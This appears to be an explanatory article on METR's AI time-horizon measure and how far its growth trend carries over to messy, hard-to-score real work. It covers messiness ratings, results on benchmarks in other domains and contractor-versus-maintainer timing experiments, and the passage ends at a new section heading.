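# Task messiness and whether METR's AI time horizons carry over to real work

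## What a time horizon measures, and how METR's tasks differ from real work

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an AI system has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing it. A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizons of the best systems have grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters often extend the curve to guess when AI will handle projects that take a person weeks.

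METR's time-horizon trend comes from software tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. A lot of paid work has neither, so researchers dispute how far the trend holds for real work. The dispute mixes two questions that can have different answers: how much worse AI does on messy work than on tidy work of the same length, and whether it improves more slowly on messy work.

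### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and take people between a minute and 30 hours. One of them, which takes about an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The remaining 66, called SWAA, are single actions that take seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password.

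METR timed skilled people, called baseliners, whom it paid to do the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. The RE-Bench problems count as eight hours by design, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks themselves. Each AI system, with tools for running code and commands, then attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it set the pass mark at a human level of performance.

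For each AI system the researchers then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates success to task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit takes t from the human times and finds the h and β that best match the system's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

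For a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, using natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + t/h). The system has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

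An AI system with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of those tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon also does not measure how long an AI system runs, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

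METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, though many employers would care more about that one. Measuring it would require a large number of very short tasks with almost no errors in them, because at that level a few broken tasks would badly distort the result.

### The trend in 2025 and now

In the original paper, the 50% time horizon of the best systems doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days.

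In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, a version it calls TH1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks, because the old suite had given 165 days for the period since 2023. The new suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

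Models soon became too capable for TH1.1 to measure well. In March 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable.

The current figures date from November 2026 and draw on newer, harder tasks (TH2). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that those of public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They also tested models on work that is hard to score.

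METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimate of any single time horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain that if a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model's time horizon comes out too long, and the trend line moves up but keeps the same slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between baseliners would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the AI systems' time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a possible bias that remains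 untested.

Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may make growth in 2023 and 2024 overstate progress, because the best systems were moving through that range. It can't explain the pace since then, when time horizons have been hours long.

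### What the tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues name five ways in which all three task sets differ from real work:

- A program computes the score. Solutions must therefore fit a set format, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and leaves less need for judgement about what a good result would be.
- No task involves other agents, so the AI system never has to coordinate with anyone or compete against them.
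- Resources are rarely tight. None of the SWAA tasks and few of the HCAST tasks depend on making good use of something in short supply.
- Single mistakes seldom do much damage. In chess one blunder can lose the game, but METR mostly avoided tasks like that, partly because timing people on them would cost more.
- The environment is static. Nothing much changes unless the AI system changes it, while a real project often moves on as someone works on it.

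All five differences probably make METR's tasks easier than real ones of the same length, and they are among the 16 "messiness" factors on which the researchers rated their tasks. METR also confirmed that a person could complete every task from the instructions given, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary assignments.

### Whose time the human times measure

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use to do a task, but that is missing from the task description and that most outside experts don't have. For example, someone who maintains a software package may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package, and will know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its tasks to need little context, and its baseliners attempted them as outsiders.

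A small experiment in the paper shows how much that can matter. The researchers took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of METR's internal code repositories, and split one in two because it contained two separate jobs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all six, and outside contractors attempted some of them to provide a human comparison. Maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's pull request (a proposed change that someone must review before it is merged into the code). A score of 1 meant they could merge the change as it was, 0.75 that it had only minor faults, 0.25 that it needed fixes before merging, and 0 that it was fundamentally wrong.

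The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Issue 1, a plotting step that crashed with a missing-file error, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Issue 8, a change to a statistical routine, took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still wasn't good enough to merge.

The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The formula gives a rough check, using o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and β = 1 as before. Across the four issues with times from both groups, it predicts an average success rate of 83% from the maintainers' times and 31% from the contractors'. Maintainers gave o1's attempts at those issues an average score of 0.43.

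Issue 11, the odd case, asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, but the three models failed to solve it in about 30 combined attempts. Contractors and models also seemed to struggle for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a working codebase.

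All of this rests on little evidence. The range of 5 to 18 comes from four contractor attempts, one per issue. One attempt fell short of the standard for merging, and another was on a slightly different version of the issue. All the issues came from one repository, and the models date from 2024. The ratio is probably also smaller for longer jobs, because the hour a newcomer spends finding their way around adds proportionally less to a long job than to a five-minute fix. When the researchers watched recordings of baseliners on 5-to-15-minute tasks, they saw them spend between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

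Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, and METR's own guidance reflects it. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. A time horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 27 hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's baseliners were probably more skilled than the average software engineer and so finished sooner, but the experiment suggests that when work requires a lot of context, lacking it can affect completion times far more than that difference in skill.

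### Level and slope

Suppose AI's time horizon on messy work is a tenth of its time horizon on METR's tasks. Whether that gap is large depends on how it changes over time. The level is how long the time horizon is at a given date, and the slope is how fast it grows. If messy work has a lower level but the same slope, AI reaches the same time horizons on messy work, only later. The delay is the number of doublings in the gap multiplied by the doubling time. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the delay is 12 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months and 23 months at the older doubling time of seven months. Even the gap between maintainers and contractors, taken at face value, would mean a delay of only 8 to 15 months at the current rate.

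If the time horizon grows more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, the gap between them keeps widening. Kwa and colleagues worked through an example with o1, whose time horizon of 39 minutes was about eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At one doubling every 218 days, AI would reach a one-month time horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Starting from half o1's time horizon would add one doubling, or 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, that would add 4.8 years.

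That contrast is less stark now because the milestone is closer. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes only 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If the doubling time were twice as long, at 7.2 months, it would take another nine and a half months, slightly less than the 12 months that a tenfold shorter time horizon would add. For a working year of 2,000 hours, slower growth again adds the longer delay, 22 months compared with 12 for the shorter time horizon. In the worst case for transfer, which combines both, AI's time horizon on messy work would be 2.7 hours and double every 7.2 months, reaching a working month in about three and a half years.

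## METR's messiness ratings and what they show

Messy work has features that benchmarks usually leave out, such as vague instructions, unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 such features. AI systems did clearly worse on the messier tasks, but improved about as fast on them as on the tidier ones. But even the messiest of these tasks are tidier than a job like writing a research paper.

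### What agents got wrong

The idea of rating messiness came partly from reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. The researchers randomly sampled 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by cause. GPT-4's most common failure was repeating an action that hadn't worked (12 of its 31 runs, compared with two of o1's 32). Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, often before looking at all the relevant code. The samples aren't quite comparable, because o1 had solved the easier tasks and so failed on harder ones.

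Contractors also read every run on five groups of tasks where newer models had improved a lot, and found that agents still had trouble telling whether an answer was right when they had no easy way to check it, such as a test to run. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", ask the agent to work out a hidden function while keeping the number of probes low.

Agents also tended to assume they knew how to do a task instead of looking for information. The instructions for one task mentioned a document explaining how to send requests to a program. Agents typically guessed the requests and opened the document only after getting an error. In a security puzzle involving a file with an unknown text encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another. The researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

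These cases show how agents fail, but they don't isolate the cause. "Blackbox", for example, combines weak feedback, a need to seek out information, and probes that use up resources.

### The 16 factors

Kwa and colleagues chose features that they expected to make real tasks harder than METR's and to affect how well AI does. The 16 factors fall roughly into seven groups:

- Feedback and success criteria. A task is messier if a program alone can't score it, if it gives the agent no way to check its answer along the way, or if it leaves out scoring details that affect what the agent should do. It is also messier if an answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, as long as the scoring checks for this. A language model that takes a minute to produce each word might pass every stated test, for example, but nobody would want it. The last factor in this group is difficulty in telling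 whether the agent's own actions caused a result, as in a computer system that sometimes slows down by itself.
- Limited resources. Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses.
- Irreversible mistakes. One factor is that the agent can't easily get back to the starting state. The other concerns a fairly weak performer, at the 20th percentile of people with the right background. It applies if that person would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their achievable score in the first half of their time on the task.
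- Changing environments. Things that matter for success change even if the agent does nothing.
- Coordination and competition. The agent has to coordinate with others or run several processes in real time, or it faces an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.
- Novelty. An unusual constraint accounts for much of the difficulty, or the agent has to find out things it couldn't be expected to know. Two rarer demands are that the agent modify itself or build itself a tool, and that it make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks.
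- Real-life source. The task comes from a real problem or represents a complete real job, and nobody has cut it down to something smaller.

Two contractors and one researcher marked whether each factor was present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16, so coming from real life counts as much as requiring the agent to improve itself.

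The mean messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. METR's design makes high scores unlikely. For instance, a program grades every task, so the messiness factor for grading that isn't purely automatic can rarely apply.

### How much worse AI does on messier tasks

To separate messiness from length, the researchers used the excess success rate, which is the actual success rate on a task minus the rate predicted from its length. On HCAST tasks, it fell by about 8.1 percentage points for each additional messiness factor. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in excess success rates (R² = 0.251). Some of the rest comes from things that affect many models alike, since excess success, measured as a proportion of the predicted rate, had an average correlation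 of 0.38 between models.

If a task's length predicts a 60% success rate and the task has four more messiness factors than average, the expected success rate falls by 4 × 8.1 = 32.4 percentage points, to about 28%. This assumes that AI does as well as length predicts on tasks of average messiness. In the time-horizon formula with β = 1, AI would also have a 28% success rate on a task of average messiness that was almost four times as long. The four extra factors would therefore set AI back by about two doublings of the time horizon, or seven months at the current rate.

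The same line gives an impossible success rate for much messier work. A score of 12 is 8.8 factors above average, which would lower the success rate by 71 points, from 60% to −11%. Kwa and colleagues offer the line only as a rough summary, and none of their tasks scores above 8. An S-shaped curve that matches the four-factor example would put success at about 7%, as if the task were 20 times as long. That would mean a delay of about 16 months, but these figures are still guesses.

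Even within the measured range, the 8.1-point figure could overstate or understate the effect of messiness. Kwa and colleagues picked factors that seemed to cause AI trouble and expected each one to make tasks harder. They acknowledge that the factors are "at least somewhat adversarially selected" against the models of the time. This probably exaggerates the effect, and they expect adjustments based on the score to work less well for models released much earlier or later. But longer tasks also tend to be messier, so the prediction from length already includes part of the effect of messiness, which makes the remaining effect look smaller.

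It is also hard to guess which kinds of mess will make a task harder for AI. In one experiment, the researchers took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original question, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and then guessed. Without that name, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but the time-horizon method would have predicted a lower success rate for o1, because the changed task took people more than twice as long.

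### Whether AI improves more slowly on messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a tidier half and compared AI progress on each. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They also found no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off. At face value, messiness lowers AI performance but does not slow its improvement.

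That is encouraging for transfer to real work, but the comparison covers a narrow range of messiness. The mean score is 3.2 and the maximum is 8, so many tasks in the messier half probably have only a few more messiness factors than those in the tidier half. The range is even narrower for tasks under an hour, because very few short tasks have high scores. If progress slows only when many messiness factors occur together, this comparison would not detect the slowdown.

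Equal gains in success rates also don't guarantee equal growth in time horizons. In the formula with β = 1, raising success from 5% to 45% requires a time horizon about 16 times as long, while raising it from 30% to 70% requires one about five times as long. AI's time horizon could therefore have grown faster or more slowly on the messier half than on the tidier half, depending on the success rate at which each started.

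The way the researchers chose the factors is less of a problem for comparing progress than for comparing levels of performance. Choosing features that troubled the models of early 2025 should lower success on the messier half towards the end of the period, making progress there look slower, but success rose by similar amounts on both halves. However, the comparison can't detect slower progress caused by features that the researchers didn't think of or that their tasks don't contain.

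### Objections and METR's replies

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR put the wrong result in its headline. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks, which Witkin considers the most realistic. METR had not commented when the article came out.

The 30% figure is a fair warning that success on messier tasks is low, but it also reflects task length, because it covers tasks of all lengths and the messier ones tend to be longer. On tasks under an hour, success in the messier half rose by 40 points, so it must have reached at least 40%. The overall figure is therefore low partly because of long tasks, and the time horizon already accounts for length.

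Witkin thinks errors in the data may also affect the slope. Of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in METR's suite, 11 have published solutions and another 10 consist of public tasks without published solutions. Models may have seen some of this material in training, which would raise their success on some tasks but not others. If so, part of the progress on METR's tasks would not carry over to new work, whether messy or tidy.

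A more basic objection is that none of METR's tasks are really messy. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, attributes this view to a METR colleague in an interview for Filan's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The colleague argues that every task comes with instructions for what to do and is scored by a program, whereas much of the challenge in real work is figuring out what to do. Rein sees this kind of subjectivity as the biggest problem with messiness ratings. If the colleague is right, the messier half of the tasks is only slightly less tidy than the other half, so the similar slopes for the two halves are weak evidence about real work. Other critics say the messiness factors don't capture the need for original ideas.

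In a January note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors concedes much of this, listing messiness and poorly defined goals among the ways real work differs from METR's tasks. The author adds that it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, because AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade. The author also says there is too little data for some analyses of subsets of tasks, a warning that seems to apply to the split by messiness, but stands by the long-run slope for software and research tasks.

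In a March note, METR (2026) says the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons, ahead of the choice of statistical method. One reason is that tasks differ in topic and messiness, so the results depend on which kinds of task are common at a given length. In the interview with Filan, Rein's best guess is that METR will keep using time horizons but adjust them for factors like topic and messiness.

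### A second set of ratings

In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data looked for those factors by having GPT-5.4 rate each HCAST and RE-Bench task. GPT-5.4 first explored the task with the same tools as an agent attempting it, then rated it on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no questions. The factors included whether the agent could easily check its score, whether it could recover from mistakes, whether the task resembled those that models train on, and whether known methods would be enough to solve it.

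The researcher refined the ratings on a small subset of tasks and recorded which factors looked most promising before analysing the full set. The researcher measured difficulty as the gap between AI's actual success rate and the rate predicted from a task's length, averaged over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

The three most promising factors had small effects with wide margins of error, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Only one factor in a wider set, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

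That factor is close to the opposite of METR's "novel situation", so the two sets of ratings are somewhat consistent on novelty, but they aren't clearly consistent on feedback. Two of the three most promising factors combined easy ways to check progress with no need for new ideas or methods, and neither factor had a clear effect.

The weak results don't refute METR's finding. METR added 16 factors into one score, while the re-rating tested factors individually and in small combinations, and a single factor's effect is harder to detect. The re-rating also covered models more than a year newer than most in METR's analysis, and Kwa and colleagues had expected their messiness score to work less well for later models. Noisy ratings could also explain the results, since the researcher spot-checked only some of them.

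The researcher still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than others, and thinks the most likely causes are how closely a task resembles the training data and whether an agent can improve its answer in small steps. These differences may be much clearer outside METR's suite, where tasks vary more and a program can't always score them.

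## Time horizons in other domains and on tasks that are hard to score

METR's suite consists of software and research tasks, so its trend could be specific to those tasks. To check, METR has applied the time-horizon method to other organisations' benchmarks, both in software and in very different domains. Time horizons on those benchmarks differ greatly in length, but most grow about as fast as on METR's own tasks. METR has also tested models on work that no program can score. Models do worse on that work, and their rate of improvement is much harder to estimate.

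### Real software issues

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects, limited to issues with clear descriptions and fixes that a program can check. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published scores from late 2023 through 2024, time horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

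The 70-day figure is probably too short, because the human times were estimated. Annotators judged how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They put the easiest issues at about 4 minutes, but METR's baseliners took about 33 minutes. This error most affects weak models, which solve little besides the easiest issues. Their time horizons come out far too short, which makes later models seem to have improved more than they did.

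Suppose two models came out 280 days apart, and the annotators' estimates give them time horizons of 4 and 64 minutes. That is four doublings, or one every 70 days. If the issues estimated at 4 minutes really take 33, and those estimated at 64 really take 128, the time horizon doubled only about twice, or once every 140 days. The doubling time changes because the estimates are too low by a larger factor for short tasks than for long ones.

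SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence that AI improves faster on real issues than on METR's tasks, and stronger evidence that it doesn't improve more slowly. The issues are real, but filtering removed much of their messiness, and maintainers wouldn't merge every fix that passes the tests.

### Nine benchmarks and a self-driving system

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to mathematics, science, computer use, video and driving. It used nine existing benchmarks, plus driving records for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Few of these sources included good data on how long the tasks take people.

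| Source | What it tests | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | Annotators' estimates |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard problems |
| MATH | Maths contest problems | One researcher's times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder maths contest problems | Estimates of how test-takers should divide up a three-hour exam |
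| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from images of the screen | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Simulated robot-arm tasks | Length of demonstrations |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between interventions, converted to time at assumed speeds |

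The times for LiveCodeBench, MATH and Mock AIME all come from the experience of one person, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper. He timed himself on the MATH problems, got 24 of the 28 right, and based the programming times on his practice for job interviews.

For three benchmarks, the researchers also lengthened the human times to account for failed attempts. The adjusted time is the total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until someone succeeded. On OSWorld, where people succeed 72% of the time, this adds 38%. The effect is much larger on Mock AIME, where the last question should take a test-taker about 24 minutes but counts as roughly four hours, because only about one in ten people at the chosen ability level would solve it. A long time horizon in contest maths therefore partly reflects AI's ability to solve problems most people can't, which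 is different from the ability to carry out a long project.

### Estimating a time horizon from a single score

Some benchmarks have published scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups. For these, METR fitted both the time horizon and the steepness of the success curve, much as in the original paper, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Most published results, though, are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to determine both numbers. For those, METR assumed the average steepness found on its own tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the time horizon that would produce the published score.

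Suppose a model scores 10% on a benchmark where every task takes people two minutes, and each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of failure by 1.8. Its odds of failure at two minutes are nine to one, so the task length has to be halved about 3.7 times to reach even odds. That gives a time horizon of about nine seconds, even though the benchmark has no tasks that short. If each doubling multiplied the odds by 2.7 instead, the same score would give a time horizon of 26 seconds.

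As a check, the researchers ran the single-score method on METR's own tasks. The time horizons differed from the originals by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. But for contest maths, science questions and LiveCodeBench, single scores gave faster growth than the more detailed data did, for a different reason each time. METR had no task-level scores for OSWorld or WebArena, so growth in computer use may look faster than it was. Fithian also later found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, which casts doubt on the assumption of constant steepness for short tasks.

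### Levels and slopes in 2025

The software and reasoning benchmarks, which were METR's tasks, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond and the maths contests, formed one cluster. The best models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on them, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's tasks were in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months.

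Time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap is five to seven doublings, which fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of it. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found such clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned the right steps. But models did just as badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image, so poor clicking may not be the whole explanation.

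Tesla's software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without a human intervention as success on an hour-long task. If interventions come at random at a constant rate, the 50% time horizon is 0.69 times the average time between them. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may have used the software only where they expected it to work. METR also thought that Waymo, a rival that doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead, so Tesla's figures don't measure what the best self-driving systems could do.

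Time horizons are a poor measure of ability on video questions, because a question about a long video needn't involve more steps than one about a short video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its time horizon above 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect of length, the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

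Price was no better than video length as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to how much a job paid. This surprised METR because the jobs seem similar to those in other software benchmarks.

Many of the other time horizons are also extrapolations beyond the lengths of the tasks tested. The longest LiveCodeBench problems are assigned a length of 80 minutes, so any time horizon above that assumes that success rates follow the same curve on longer problems. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so there is no reliable way to estimate the question length at which their success rate would fall to 50%.

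All these levels are long out of date. If the time horizon for computer use kept doubling every four months after March 2025, it would have grown from about two minutes to about an hour by November 2026. Checking this projection would require computer tasks that take people hours.

### Checkable tasks in every domain

The July 2025 comparison makes it unlikely that fast growth in time horizons is specific to METR's suite. It also shows that the time horizon in one domain is a poor guide to the time horizon in another. But except for driving, all the evidence comes from benchmarks, whose tasks are easy to run and score. METR expects real tasks in each domain to be harder than the benchmark versions, and says it doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. The comparison doesn't answer that question, which is the main one about transfer.

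The choice of benchmarks may also make growth look faster than it is. People tend to build a benchmark when they expect progress on it soon, and domains where AI isn't improving may never get one. The only data from everyday use, Tesla's driving records, showed the slowest growth, which is a little worrying. But one company's cars are weak evidence, and driving demands unusually high reliability.

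Computer use was the only domain with very short time horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up or stagnates in areas where it is weak. The benchmarks also contain almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. If automating a whole job depends on the last skill that AI acquires, benchmarks on which AI already does fairly well could miss that skill.

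### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's tests from November 2026 include work with no automatic score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement that matters in AI research, where someone has to decide what is worth testing and whether a line of reasoning is sound. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

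Newer models are nevertheless getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These ratings and the verdict that no AI-designed evaluation was useful can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a proposal might be competent but not one METR would want to run.

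Models do much worse on hard-to-score tasks than on tasks that can be checked automatically. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and that models have also improved on hard-to-score tasks.

It is unclear how fast that progress is. At the current rate, time horizons on checkable tasks grow about tenfold in a year. Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it could be a smaller or larger step than that, because the grades aren't tied to how long the work takes people. To compare the two, METR would need to know how long people take to produce evaluations of each quality. Matt Putz, a co-author of the November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

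The models may have fallen short because they lacked context as well as judgement. What METR finds useful depends partly on what it has already tried and what it plans to measure next. Outside experts might lack this context too, as the contractors did in METR's experiment with its own code. Scores from skilled outsiders on the same design task would help separate the two explanations. The philosophy test has a different problem. No program can measure how good an argument is, so people have to set the standard, and a model that disagrees with them will usually look wrong.

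Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor also said that a fuller understanding needs much more work. That seems right, since two kinds of human-graded task are enough to show a gap but not to measure its size across office work or research in general.

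### Why training may favour checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning gives us reason to expect AI to improve faster on work that a program can check. A model attempts a problem many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a huge number of scores that are accurate and easy to produce. In programming, running tests provides them, and in maths, a checker can compare the answer with a known one. A decision about which research direction to pursue is harder to score, because it may take years to prove good or bad, and even then luck may have played a large part.

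The LessWrong essay *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common version of this argument, in which the slow feedback is a reason to expect a longer wait for AI that can work as a research intern. Developers can replace the missing scores with ratings from people or other models, or with simulated research, but proponents think these substitutes won't be good enough. Even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be.

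If this is right, time horizons are growing faster on checkable tasks, as well as being longer. The benchmark comparisons can't rule that out, because developers can train on tasks like those in every benchmark. The similar gains on the messier and tidier halves of METR's suite can't rule it out either, because a program scores both halves. Some of METR's judgements about new models also apply only to checkable work. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of a strong result on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and information from Anthropic.

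The argument is weaker if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check. For example, designing an evaluation requires programming and knowing how experiments go wrong, and models can practise both on problems with clear answers. The improvement on METR's design task is consistent with this carry-over, but also with improved training on human ratings.

Progress on hard-to-score work may also be easy to miss. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* looks at how successive models handled the code for one experiment. In 2023 the task was far beyond them, and each new generation got a little further but still failed to reproduce the whole experiment. A record of only complete successes would have shown no progress across those generations. The essay suggests that the ability to come up with research ideas could be building up in the same way, and might then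 seem to appear suddenly.

That could happen when a project has many parts that must all be right. If there are ten parts and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per part it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Most of the improvement in the parts therefore comes before the whole project looks feasible. But a model that wasn't improving at all would also produce a long run of failures, so hidden progress is only a possibility until someone measures the parts. The essay's author has been building benchmarks to do that, and METR's grades for evaluation design are a rough version of the same idea, since they can register improvement before anyone finds the results useful.

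## Evidence from real work

In 2025 the best AI systems had time horizons of about an hour, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives three reasons. First, time horizons differ so much between domains that one measured on software is weak evidence about other work. In chess, a similar analysis would have given computers time horizons of hours or days by the early 1990s. Second, many jobs need far more than 50% reliability. By the essay's rough extrapolation, a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability falls to less than a minute at 99%. Third, real tasks are bundled with other tasks and with knowledge that nobody has written down. To answer an email about a job, an AI system would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk.

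The essay doesn't try to say how much each reason matters. That takes measurements on real work, and several now exist.

### Tests judged by people or by the clock

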